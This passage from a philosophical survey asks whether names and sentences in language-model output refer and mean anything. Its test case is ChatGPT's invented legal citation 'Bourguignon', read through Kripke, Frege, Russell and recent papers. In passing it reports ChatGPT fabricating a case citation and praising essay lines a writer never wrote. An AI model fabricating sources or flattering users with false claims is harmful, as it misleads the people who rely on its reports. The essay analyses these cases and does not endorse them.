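Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they produce refer anyway. The argument depends on when a speaker needs the intention Kripke describes, which is to use a name with the same reference as the person they learned it from. People who already know a name use it automatically, so their later uses require only that they do not intend to change its reference. A system without intentions trivially meets that condition. Acquiring a name requires more than producing the same word, because something has to make later uses continuous with earlier ones in the chain.

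In Kripke's account, people who learn a name from others must intend to use it for the same thing. He introduced this condition to exclude cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Koch sees no need for the intention in a language model, which cannot decide to give an old name a new bearer. He argues that the model's design fills the same role, because developers build models to apply words just as the training text does.

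In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green (2025) calls this description of the design contentious. Models represent words as vectors (long lists of numbers), and there is no agreement that people do anything similar. A text-only model also can't look at a beach ball and describe it as red, as the people who wrote its training text could. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that the claim was about what developers build models to do, and that two quite different mechanisms can continue the same practice. The beach ball example doesn't count against a causal theory of reference, which never required speakers to recognize what they name.

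Green prefers to avoid the causal theory and borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is the act of uttering words as words of a language, in conformity with its grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili can perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, so the speaker may have said something true without knowing what it was. Dust that settled into the same shape would not contain any words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern, whereas it does play a part in producing a language model's output. Green concludes that models perform phatic acts and that their words, including names, have their ordinary meaning.

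Koch has two replies. First, Austin's definition seems to require an intention after all, because a competent English speaker who makes a cough that happens to sound exactly like "go" has not uttered the word. Second, he gives a counterexample. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" at random and somebody somewhere happens to have that name, he has not referred to that person, although his grammar was perfect.

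The second reply is stronger, though Green could answer that a made-up name has no ordinary meaning for a phatic act to carry. That answer would save the account but also show how much it leaves out. Green explains how a model's "Peano" can have whatever reference the name has in English, but not how the name got that reference. A causal chain is still a plausible explanation.

### Accounts based on purpose

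In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) argues that Koch's conclusion is roughly right but the reasoning behind it is wrong. According to Wheeler, training uses text only as data about which words follow which. Similarly, someone counting how often "and" appears in a shelf of philosophy books would get the same number whether or not Kant was expressing propositions. On this view, a model does not join the chains that run through its training text.

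The comparison is not entirely fair, because counting "and" produces a number, while training on Kant's books helps produce a system that prints "Kant" where a person would. Wheeler also cites ChatGPT's account of how it works, but another answer in the appendix describes training as preserving "the same causal continuity that secures reference for human speakers", so these answers give little support to either side.

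Wheeler argues instead that names in model output refer because of what the designers built the system to do. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account. When their bank's software sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although no employee was thinking of either. Likewise, a thermostat that displays 70.3°F can display a truth without having thoughts, because its designers made it to show the temperature. Wheeler connects this with the philosopher Ruth Millikan's notion of a proper function, which is what a thing is supposed to do rather than what it happens to do. ChatGPT's designers meant it to give true and relevant answers. On this view, an exact duplicate that formed by accident would not state truths, even if it printed the same sentences.

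Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for any account of this kind. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the second team's model to produce meaningful text. Truth is also not an obvious purpose of pretraining, so Wheeler's account fits a finished chatbot better than the pretrained model that developers made it from.

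Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, rely on what training selects for rather than on what anyone intended. They begin with a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up characters and find other characters, but never learns what any of them stand for. Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could have meaning of their own, apart from what people read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same about the vectors inside a language model. They distinguish this problem from other things called "grounding", such as a link to the senses.

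In a later summary of their argument, they give two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, even indirectly, and training or evolution must have selected the state because carrying that information led to success. Human writing carries information about the world it describes, so a model can meet the first condition through text. It can meet the second if developers reward accurate answers during post-training, because this tends to preserve internal states that track the facts. A model does not need a camera to meet these conditions, and adding one would not be enough without the right kind of training.

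Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is about internal states and the outputs those states help produce, and they do not claim that models understand anything. Lederman and Mahowald object that models seem to produce meaningful text even without post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the pieces' positions, because those positions determine which moves are legal. It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary text, where a false sentence can be as easy to predict as a true one.

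### How new sentences inherit meaning

Even if individual names refer, models constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald try to explain how such a sentence could have meaning without assuming that the model has beliefs or intentions. To extend derivative reference from photocopies to new sentences, they consider a series of simple programs called n-gram models. An n-gram model chooses each word by looking at the n − 1 words before it:

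p(w | h) = count(h followed by w) / count(h)

Here h is the sequence of preceding words, w is a possible next word, and the counts come from the training text. When n is 1, there is no h, and the probability of a word is its share of the text. This is the unigram model, their program that copies single words at random. When n is 1,000, almost any h occurs only once in the training text, so the program copies whole passages.

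| System | How it produces text | Do its names refer? | Do its sentences have meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | Copies a whole page | Yes | Yes |
| Unigram model | Copies single words at random | Yes | No |
| Bigram or trigram model | Looks back one or two words | Yes | Probably not, if they are long |
| n-gram model with n = 1,000 | Copies long passages | Yes | Yes |
| Name-swapping program | Replaces the names in a sentence with others from its data | Yes | Yes |
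| Large language model | Predicts tokens from a long context | Yes | Yes |

These are Lederman and Mahowald's verdicts. A bigram model that prints "Shakespeare wrote plays" outputs "plays" only because the previous word was "wrote", so nothing connects "plays" with "Shakespeare" directly. The name-swapping program is the important case because it produces new sentences. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it seems meaningful. The name comes from one piece of human writing and the rest of the sentence from another, and the program reliably preserves the grammar that joins them.

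Grammar alone is not enough, because a grammatical string can be nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose intelligibility, which means that someone could understand the string in line with the conventions of the language. Their rough test of whether a system's output depends on intelligibility in the right way is that intelligible training text should lead to intelligible output, and gibberish should lead to gibberish. Large language models pass both parts. An intelligible sentence can still be false, such as "Shakespeare was born in 2023", so a model's tendency to print falsehoods does not count against its sentences having meaning.

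The weak point is the idea that a large language model copies words. A unigram model selects one particular occurrence of "Shakespeare", but a neural network's weights reflect all of them at once. This doesn't matter when nearly every occurrence refers to the same person, but it can when people share a name. Green's example is "Aristotle", which refers to the philosopher in some texts and to the shipping magnate Onassis in others. Green thinks context will often settle which one a model's output refers to, but that sometimes nothing will. Mandelkern and Linzen say much the same about "kiwi", which can refer to the bird or the fruit. If a model attributes an invented article to "J. Smith", the context may not help, and there may be no fact about which J. Smith the name refers to.

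### What each view implies about Bourguignon

None of these views gives *Bourguignon* a bearer. They disagree about the rest of the citation, and about what went wrong.

On the accounts of Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, and Lederman and Mahowald, the abbreviations "3d Dep't" and "A.D.3d" in ChatGPT's answer can refer, because people have long used them for the court and the reports. "Bourguignon" also has a history, as a surname and as a French word in beef recipes. That history may help explain why the model printed the name, but it doesn't connect the name to a worker who appealed in 2014. The case title as a whole has no known history before ChatGPT produced it, so it had no reference to inherit.

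Koch allows that a model could introduce a new name by giving a description (a baptism), and that users might then pick up the name. If ChatGPT's answer was a baptism of this kind, the description was something like "the Third Department's 2014 decision that H", where H is the minimum-wage rule Lee wanted. As far as anyone knows, no decision fits that description, so the name would refer to nothing. Names that a model coins for something that exists raise a separate problem.

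Suppose a clerk discovers a forgotten decision with exactly the title, court and year that ChatGPT gave. On the cluster theory, the citation probably referred to that decision all along. On the causal theory, it did not, unless text about the decision had influenced the model. Otherwise, the match would be a coincidence, as with "Buguhajorishka". Green's account needs the same restriction to avoid Koch's counterexample, because grammatical form cannot connect the title to a decision that nobody was talking about.

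If Ostertag's doubts are justified, "3d Dep't" in ChatGPT's answer does not refer to anything either, and neither would "*Park v. Kim*". The difference between real and fabricated sources then appears only when a person uses the output. In her brief, Lee could refer to the Third Department in the ordinary way. She presumably also meant to use "*Bourguignon*" for whatever decision ChatGPT's answer named, which is the intention Kripke requires. The name was still empty, because an intention to preserve reference cannot create it. Baggio and Murphy would also say that only Lee could refer to the court, though they could add that ChatGPT's answer was about New York workers' compensation.

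The views based on purpose make the citation look more like a malfunction. Wheeler thinks that names in model output work roughly like descriptions, and no decision fits this one. ChatGPT's answer would then resemble a wrong temperature reading from a thermostat that its designers meant to be accurate. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, some of the model's internal states may well represent the Third Department, but no state can carry information about a decision that was never made.

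Lederman and Mahowald's account applies most directly to the full sentence "*Bourguignon* held that H". The sentence is intelligible, and a large language model would produce it by the same kind of process as its other sentences, so it seems to pass their test, as "Plato was born in 1564" does. Unlike "Plato", however, "*Bourguignon*" has no bearer. At most, the model's sentence has the meaning the same words would have if Lee had written them, and philosophers disagree about what a sentence with an empty name means even when a person writes it.

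## Whether model output means anything without intentions behind it

Koch and Green both allow that a name can refer even when the system that prints it means nothing by it. But an influential tradition in philosophy holds that marks have meaning only if somebody means something by them. If that is right, ChatGPT's sentence "*Bourguignon* held that H" has no meaning, so it isn't false.

### The octopus test

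Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave an early version of this worry in a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that knows no English and has never seen the islands taps the cable. It is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything.

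Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and communicative intents, which are what people use those forms to convey. They argue that a system that has seen only the forms cannot learn which intents go with them. In their thought experiment, an octopus that has learned only the patterns in two people's messages impersonates one of them and praises an invention by the other, called A. A finds the praise meaningful because she supplies all of its meaning herself.

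In December 2019, Bender and Koller typed A's plea for help with the bear into GPT-2, an early language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, after training on vastly more text than A and B exchanged. This counts against the prediction that such a system would fail this kind of test, though good advice alone doesn't show that a model has learned what "bear" means. The argument also covers only systems trained purely to predict strings, whereas developers now also train chatbots on people's ratings and often on images.

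More importantly, it is an argument about what a system can learn. Bender and Koller recognize that expressions also have a conventional meaning in a language such as English. "Cool idea" could have its conventional meaning when it reaches A's island even if the octopus never learned it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue directly about the output:

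1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models do not have intentions of that kind.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Literal meaning is what the words themselves express on a particular occasion, not what someone might hint at by using them. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks chatbots print meaningful sentences has to reject at least one premise.

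### Why literal meaning might require intentions

Suppose Sita mistakes a sports bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

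Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, only the speaker's intention seems able to settle which reading is correct. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 centimeters tall, is true if the speaker is comparing him with boys his age and false if the comparison is with people in general. If a model has no intentions, its output would leave all these choices open.

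Examples like these don't cast doubt on the meaning of an unambiguous sentence, and legal citations are nearly unambiguous. New York lawyers, for instance, use "A.D.3d" for a single series of reports. Only the general form of the argument therefore applies to *Bourguignon*. It starts from the fact that marks have no meaning in themselves, and people could interpret them according to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions narrow the choice, but they vary. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the speaker's intention has to determine which conventions apply.

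They don't think a speaker can mean whatever she likes. Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. They also don't require conscious thoughts about conventions, which small children lack. An implicit intention is enough, and a speaker has one when her thought explains her words. Sita has one concept of the animal and another of the sports equipment, and her concept of the animal led her to say "bat". This makes the first premise more plausible but the second harder to defend, since a program might have internal states that play a similar role.

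### Whether models have such intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. Tokenizers group characters by how often they occur together, so a token need not be a unit of meaning. Each token has a numerical code, and "bat" gets the same code and vector in a text about caves as in a text about cricket. Developers can train the same kind of network on protein structures or brain scans, so nothing in the design indicates that a model's vectors encode words. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens. They conclude that if a model has implicit beliefs, these are about which tokens tend to occur together.

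They contrast this with Sita giving directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the two names, remembers that the F train goes most of the way, and says so because she wants to answer truthfully. A model samples from a list of probable tokens and may print incompatible answers at different times. Sita might also choose among several wordings, but they would all express the same thought.

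The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that current models then compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the words around it. During training, the vectors for "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" move away from those for "racket" near "din" and "banging", because separating them improves prediction. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models distinguish word senses quite finely. A model can therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these can affect what it prints. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that models couldn't have intentions, although such states don't themselves amount to intentions.

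anotherpanacea objects that a description of neurons firing would not mention intentions either, yet people have them. This is a good objection to any argument that looks for intentions among a system's smallest parts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the important difference is in organization: Sita's thought about the train explains her answer, and they see nothing in a model that does the same job.

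Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the second premise. They observe that ChatGPT does things such as answer questions, and infer that it has the whole network of beliefs, desires and intentions that such behavior normally involves. Stone and Stojnić object that this does not explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system. Without that explanation, it is hard to know what evidence would show that ChatGPT has one.

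### How meaningless text could be informative

If chatbot output is meaningless, it is surprising that people read it easily and learn from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning. Suppose an ant crawling in the sand happened to leave a trail that looked like Sita's sentence about the bat. If Sita came across the trail, she would automatically read it as though a competent English speaker had written it, even though she would agree, if asked, that the ant hadn't said anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning readers attribute through this kind of pretense "ersatz meaning".

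Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly. The chatbot prints that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about which kind of bat the output concerns, but the user does well to think of the animal, because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. The user can gain knowledge this way, but not from testimony, because nobody has told the user anything. They leave open what kind of knowledge it is.

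The comparison with the ant leaves out how often the pretense succeeds. Sita would learn something from reading the ant's trail as English only by luck, but people regularly learn things from reading a chatbot's output as English. The obvious explanation is that the output tends to match the facts when its words are given their ordinary meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this and still deny that the words have those meanings, but their denial then matters less than it first seemed to.

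Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson intended. They reject Lederman and Mahowald's claim that models produce intelligible text because their training text was intelligible. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's writings would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English and print the same strings, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also print the same marks in both communities, and its copies would be meaningful in both. The community's writings are intelligible to the people who wrote them, so the example doesn't show what a model would do if its training text were unintelligible.

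### Meaning from the relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply to Bender and Koller that meaning doesn't depend on contact with the things words stand for. They favor conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. For example, postage stamps could be made of glass, exist only online, or be larger than a house. People who had never thought of such stamps would still recognize them as stamps, because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery.

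The theory works well for expressions that refer to nothing. San Francisco has no king, but people can still reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not others.

Piantadosi and Hill think that models can learn conceptual roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text. In one study they cite, a model trained only on text recovered important parts of the structure of color space. On their view, whether a given model's internal states are related in the right ways is an empirical question that its architecture and training data cannot settle. They also think that models have intentions in one sense, because a model's words come from internal states that have these roles. They think models probably do some implicit planning as well.

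Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that relations alone don't determine a meaning. For example, someone who accepts "A and B" can infer A and can infer B, and someone who accepts both A and B can infer "A and B". A model might follow these rules perfectly, but an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of truth and falsehood, without meaning "and". The rules describe the concept only if A and B already stand for things that can be true or false.

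This is a serious problem for two rules on their own. A network that also relates "and" to stamps, courts and colors would fit far fewer systems, though perhaps still more than one. Piantadosi and Hill never excluded reference, so they could add it to narrow the choice further, but their reply to Bender and Koller would then depend partly on connections to the world.

The theory works better for the ordinary words in the *Bourguignon* answer than for the name itself. "Held" and "decision" have rich connections to appeals, judges and precedents, but "*Bourguignon*", used for a 2014 decision, has hardly any connections outside the answer. If sampling had produced another surname, it would have played almost the same role. The theory can explain how a sentence about a missing decision is intelligible, but it has trouble explaining why the sentence is about that particular missing decision.

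Researchers in language processing are about as divided as philosophers are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots produce meaningful language, meaningful language requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, and Cappelen and Dever reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, arguing that it is wrong even about people, so the correct theory of human language already covers chatbots.

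The argument that words can have meaning without intentions behind them relies heavily on examples of mistakes. A doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient at that time. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor didn't intend to give the nurse any. Similarly, a quiz contestant who means to say "cats" might say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The contestant has said something false and loses the point, because "rats" keeps its meaning even when the speaker didn't intend to say it.

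According to Stone and Stojnić, which word someone has produced depends on how the mind selected it. In standard models of speech production, the concept a speaker wants to express activates an entry in a mental dictionary. Related entries become active too, and sometimes the wrong one is selected, so someone who wants to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". The speaker has produced the word that was selected, and it has its usual meaning because a causal history connects its entry to earlier uses of the word. Language models also learn words from earlier uses and select among them, so Stone and Stojnić conclude that the words the models print have their usual meanings too.

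This account fits Sita's mistake about the bat as well as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's does. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false. Their example can't show that intention matters rather than selection, because Sita's intention and selection coincide.

Stone and Stojnić treat names in the same way. On their view, the name of Kripke's aardvark "Napoleon" and the emperor's name are different words with the same spelling, like the two words "racket". Naming the aardvark therefore doesn't change what the emperor's name refers to, and no intention is needed to prevent such a change. They add that the situation in which someone introduces a name helps fix its reference, whatever the speaker intended. If a friend draws a rooster and a frog and says that Ted is the rooster, "Ted" names the rooster, even if the friend mixed up the two words and meant the frog.

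Stone and Stojnić also deny that intentions settle what pronouns refer to. Readers find something wrong with "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", even though Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and the sentence would make sense if "her" meant Thatcher. The parallel between the clauses leads readers to connect "her" with Reagan, even when the speaker plainly meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić take this as evidence that linguistic rules choose the referent. But in "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" can be either man, depending on whether the second clause describes a similar action or a response to the first. The rules therefore can't settle the referent until the relation between the clauses is settled. In a model, that relation presumably depends on internal processing, and in some cases there may be no answer.

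The human examples show that a speaker need not intend a particular word or message, but they don't show that words keep their meanings when there is no intention at all. The doctor still intended to write to someone in English, and the contestant still intended to answer a question. Stone and Stojnić try to fill this gap by comparing chatbots to chess programs, whose outputs count as moves because designers built them to follow the rules. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that people choose to treat those outputs as moves, much as they choose to read chatbot output as English.

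Stone and Stojnić also argue that people who accuse chatbots of hallucinating already assume that the output has meaning. Their main example is the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised lines she had never written. Her complaint makes sense if the output stated that the lines were in her essay. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye can make the same criticism by calling such output false on its most natural interpretation, so these complaints don't settle whether the output itself has meaning.

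### Meaning that depends on the reader

In their earlier book, Cappelen and Dever suggested that the meaning of AI output can depend on its interpreters, and that a good theory of that meaning should let them gain as much knowledge as possible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar principle when they recommend taking "bat" to mean the animal, but they treat it as advice about how to pretend, whereas Cappelen and Dever think it bears on what the output really means.

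Lederman and Mahowald object that if meaning depends on readers alone, it is hard to explain how a sentence written by a person differs from the same sentence formed by wind blowing sand. A reader could understand both equally well, but only the person's sentence would have meaning. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* traces the comparison to Knapp and Michaels, who in 1982 imagined waves leaving lines of Wordsworth on a beach.

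A defender could argue that output should be interpreted in whatever way gives readers the most knowledge. People often learn from chatbots, but nobody should expect to learn from what the wind writes, because wind doesn't track the facts. This separates chatbots from wind without attributing intentions to either. However, applying the principle to one sentence at a time would give strange results. If the minimum-wage rule H is good New York law, a reader would gain more knowledge by taking "*Bourguignon* held that H" to mean simply that H is the law, and the fabricated citation would become true. To avoid this, the principle has to select conventions for a system's output as a whole, so that "*Bourguignon* held" keeps its ordinary meaning even when that meaning teaches the reader nothing.

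### What changes when a lawyer adopts the sentence

Suppose ChatGPT printed "*Bourguignon* held that H" and Lee copied the sentence into her signed brief. The positions differ over what, if anything, the sentence meant before she copied it and what meaning she added.

| Position | ChatGPT's sentence | What Lee adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | It has no literal meaning | Both meaning and assertion |
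| Piantadosi and Hill | It has content through the roles of its concepts | An assertion |
| Stone and Stojnić | It has its ordinary English meaning | An assertion |
| Cappelen and Dever, reader-based view | It has a meaning that depends on its interpreters | An assertion |
| Cappelen and Dever, *Going Whole Hog* | ChatGPT has already asserted it | A second assertion |

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, ChatGPT's sentence is neither true nor false. It doesn't contain a failed reference either, because a name can fail to refer only if someone is using it. If ChatGPT printed "*Park v. Kim* upheld the dismissal," that sentence would be just as meaningless, and the two sentences would differ only in what a reader could learn by treating them as English. Strictly speaking, Lee could not even truthfully report that ChatGPT *said* there was such a decision.

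Copying the sentence isn't enough to assert it. The Second Circuit's opinion also prints the citation, but the judges were not telling anyone that the decision exists. Lee asserted that it does, because she offered it to the court as support for her rule. In her actual brief, she did this with the citation alone. anotherpanacea stresses that she was answerable for it as a lawyer, whereas ChatGPT has no license to lose. This difference would remain even if ChatGPT's sentence meant exactly the same thing as hers.

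Hattiangadi and Schoubye have more trouble explaining where the meaning of Lee's sentence came from. She knew what "3d Dep't" stands for, but she had no particular decision in mind and took the case name from ChatGPT. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a similar case in which Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and, without knowing which kind of bat is meant, reports "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." What Sita reports depends on what the first speaker intended, but in Lee's case there was no such intention. Either "*Bourguignon*" was meaningless in her brief too, although the judges understood it well enough to look for the decision, or she gave it a meaning herself, perhaps by thinking of it as "the decision ChatGPT found". The second answer is more plausible, but then she did more than pass on the name.

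Now suppose that drafting software inserted the sentence and Lee signed the brief without reading that page, so none of her thoughts explains the words. A judge would still say that her brief cited *Bourguignon*, just as the nurse could say that the doctor had ordered a test. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might reply that by signing, Lee expresses a general intention to put forward whatever the brief says in English. But if that intention can give meaning to a sentence she has never seen, developers who intend their chatbot to answer in English might give meaning to its sentences in the same way, much as Wheeler proposes. Lee signs a finished document, while developers release a system before it has written anything, but this difference probably doesn't matter. A bank's form letters are meaningful even though nobody at the bank may have read the finished copies.

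## What a sentence about a nonexistent source says

Suppose the words in ChatGPT's answer do have their ordinary meanings, whether because a model's words inherit them or because Lee adopted the words in her brief. "*Bourguignon*" still has no bearer, so it is unclear what the name adds to the sentences that contain it. Philosophers usually discuss this problem with names such as "Sherlock Holmes" and "Vulcan". Vulcan is the closer parallel, because it came from a mistake and not from a story: the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier posited a planet of that name in the nineteenth century to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Four sentences raise the same difficulties for the fabricated decision:

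- "*Bourguignon* held that H."
- "*Bourguignon* does not exist."
- "The model cited a case that does not exist."
- "The judge searched for *Bourguignon*."

H is still the minimum-wage rule. Most people who know the facts would say that "*Bourguignon* held that H" is false, or at least not true, and that the others are true. But if "*Bourguignon* does not exist" is true, the sentence has nothing to be about. Citing and searching also look like relations between two things, and here one of them does not exist.

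### Senses and descriptions

Gottlob Frege distinguished a name's bearer from its sense, the way the name presents that bearer. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus but have different senses. An empty name can have a sense without a bearer. On this view, "*Bourguignon* held that H" expresses a thought that people can understand and investigate. The thought is neither true nor false, because a sentence's truth value depends on what its parts stand for, and "*Bourguignon*" stands for nothing.

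Frege also held that in reports of speech and thought, words stand for their usual senses. If the same applies to searching, "The judge searched for *Bourguignon*" connects the judge with the name's sense. The name has a sense even though it refers to nothing, so the sentence can be true. As Kripke explains in *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, Frege took existence to be a property of concepts and not of individual things. "*Bourguignon* does not exist" therefore has to be reworded to say that nothing falls under a concept such as "2014 decision with this title", which is true.

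In notes from 1897 that Kripke quotes, Frege called names like "William Tell" mock proper names and sentences containing them fictitious. He thought logicians could ignore such sentences, just as physicists ignore stage thunder. But he added that Schiller's play *Don Carlos* would be largely false if someone took it as history. Lawyers present their citations as fact, so Frege's remarks give some support to calling Lee's citation false.

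Bertrand Russell treated ordinary names as abbreviated descriptions. Let Bx mean "x is a 2014 Third Department decision with the title *Bourguignon*", and let Hx mean "x held that H". Then "*Bourguignon* held that H" becomes

∃x (Bx ∧ ∀y (By → y = x) ∧ Hx)

In words, something is such a decision, nothing else is, and it held that H. This is false, because nothing satisfies the first condition. "*Bourguignon* does not exist" becomes

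¬∃x (Bx ∧ ∀y (By → y = x))

which is true and contains no name for a missing thing.

Russell's analysis also shows that "*Bourguignon* did not hold that H" is ambiguous. An opposing lawyer who says this may mean that there was exactly one such decision and it did not hold that H, which is false. Or the lawyer may only be denying that there was exactly one such decision and it held that H, which is true. "The judge searched for *Bourguignon*" is ambiguous in a similar way. It is false if it means that there was such a decision and the judge searched for it, but true if it means that the judge was trying to find a decision that met the description.

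"The model cited a case that does not exist" is false for Russell if taken literally, because he thought that everything exists. It is easy to reword, however. If Cc means "c is a citation", Pc "the model produced c", Dx "x is a decision" and Fxc "x fits c", one can write

∃c (Cc ∧ Pc ∧ ¬∃x (Dx ∧ Fxc))

The model produced a citation that matches no decision. The citation exists even if no such decision does, so the formula is true without requiring any nonexistent objects.

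Kripke objects that names don't work like descriptions. Moses could have existed without doing any of the things the Bible reports. And if a real detective happened to have done everything Sherlock Holmes does in the stories, that person still would not be Holmes. These objections have less force against a full citation, which works much like one long description. They matter more once people use "*Bourguignon*" alone to discuss what ChatGPT made up, because people can do that after forgetting the year and the department.

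### Failed presuppositions and falsehood by default

P. F. Strawson rejected Russell's analysis. In his view, people who say "The king of France is bald" presuppose that France has a king rather than assert it. When that presupposition fails, the question of whether they have said something true or false does not arise. "*Bourguignon* held that H" would be neither true nor false for the same reason.

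Yet some sentences with failed presuppositions sound plainly false. In *Nonexistence and Aboutness*, Yablo discusses Kripke's example of a person who may be too puzzled to answer when asked whether the present king of France is bald, but who will say "No!" when told that the king of France will invade us. Strawson later explained such differences by what a sentence is about. If someone asks for examples of bald notables, the reply "The king of France is bald" is about the bald notables. It sounds false because it misdescribes them as including a French king.

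The same idea applies to the brief. If someone asks what happened in *Bourguignon*, the answer "It held that H" is about that decision, which doesn't exist, so the answer has nothing to describe correctly or incorrectly. If someone asks which decisions support H, the answer "*Bourguignon* held that H" is about the decisions that support H and wrongly includes *Bourguignon* among them. Lee cited the case as support for H, so her brief is more like the second answer. That would explain why the judges' phrase "false statement of law" seems natural even if Strawson was right about presupposition.

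"*Bourguignon* does not exist" cannot presuppose that *Bourguignon* exists, because then nobody could say it truly. One solution is to treat the sentence as a comment on the name. *Empty Names, Presupposition Failure and Metalinguistic Negation* contrasts two versions of this idea. On the traditional version, the sentence is equivalent to "The name '*Bourguignon*' refers to nothing". On the newer version, a speaker uses the sentence to object to the claim that *Bourguignon* exists, and the objection is correct because the name is empty. The newer version avoids one of Kripke's criticisms, which is that Moses's existence is different from the name "Moses" having a bearer, since he might have existed even if nobody had ever called him "Moses".

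Negative free logic, which permits names that refer to nothing, gives a simpler result. Under a rule that Walters (2011) states in *Braun Defended*, a subject–predicate sentence is true if the subject term refers to something that satisfies the predicate, and false otherwise. "*Bourguignon* held that H" is false because "*Bourguignon*" refers to nothing. "*Bourguignon* exists" is false for the same reason, so its negation is true.

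The rule covers only logically simple sentences, and it can be hard to tell which those are. If searching is a simple relation, the rule wrongly makes "The judge searched for *Bourguignon*" false. A logician can avoid this by analyzing the sentence as "The judge tried to bring it about that the judge found *Bourguignon*", since people can try to do things that turn out to be impossible. "*Bourguignon* is a fabricated decision" raises the same problem. Walters suggests that in the parallel case of "Holmes is a fictional character", "fictional" may modify a whole sentence instead of describing Holmes. "Fabricated" could work the same way, and the sentence would then mean roughly that somebody or something made up a decision called *Bourguignon*.

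In *Reference Without Referents* (2005), Mark Sainsbury uses negative free logic to explain what an empty name means. To understand a name, on his account, is to know the condition for being its bearer:

For every x, "*Bourguignon*" refers to x if and only if x is *Bourguignon*.

This statement is true even though the name is empty, because nothing satisfies either side of it. It is uninformative to anyone who doesn't already understand the name, but so is the corresponding statement about "Paris", which is a meaningful name. Sainsbury distinguishes names by the practices of using them, and such a practice can begin with an attempt to name something that doesn't exist. Two empty names can therefore differ in meaning.

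### Names that contribute only their bearers

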